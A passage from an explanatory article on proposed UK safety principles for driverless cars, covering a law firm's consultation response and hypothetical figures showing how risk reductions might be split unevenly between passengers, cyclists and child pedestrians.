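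Officials said before the consultation that they particularly wanted views on these two principles, according to Clinch and Chamberlayne, lawyers at the firm Stewarts. In the firm's response, they argued that a car should have to take active steps to minimise risk, not just "seek" to minimise it, though they accepted that this might be too ambitious while the cars are new. They also thought "considerate" sounded like a lower standard than that of a careful and competent driver. They wanted the principles to expressly recognise vulnerable road users as a group, and asked the government to cover people on small electric vehicles, which the Highway Code does not yet recognise.

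Stronger verbs would not settle how to divide the risk. Suppose the passenger and the cyclist in the overtaking example each have a risk of 5 per million when a person drives. A driverless car in position A reduces the passenger's risk to 1 and leaves the cyclist's at 5. Nobody's risk has increased, so the car appears to satisfy the sixth principle, even though the passenger gets the whole benefit. If the government wants cyclists to benefit too, it needs to say so, for instance by requiring risk to fall for every group.

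The definition of "group" also matters. Suppose driverless cars cut the number of pedestrians injured in a city from 100 a year to 60, but the number of children among them rises from 10 to 15. Pedestrians as a group are safer, even though children are not. Ministers would notice this only if companies reported the ages of the people their cars injured.
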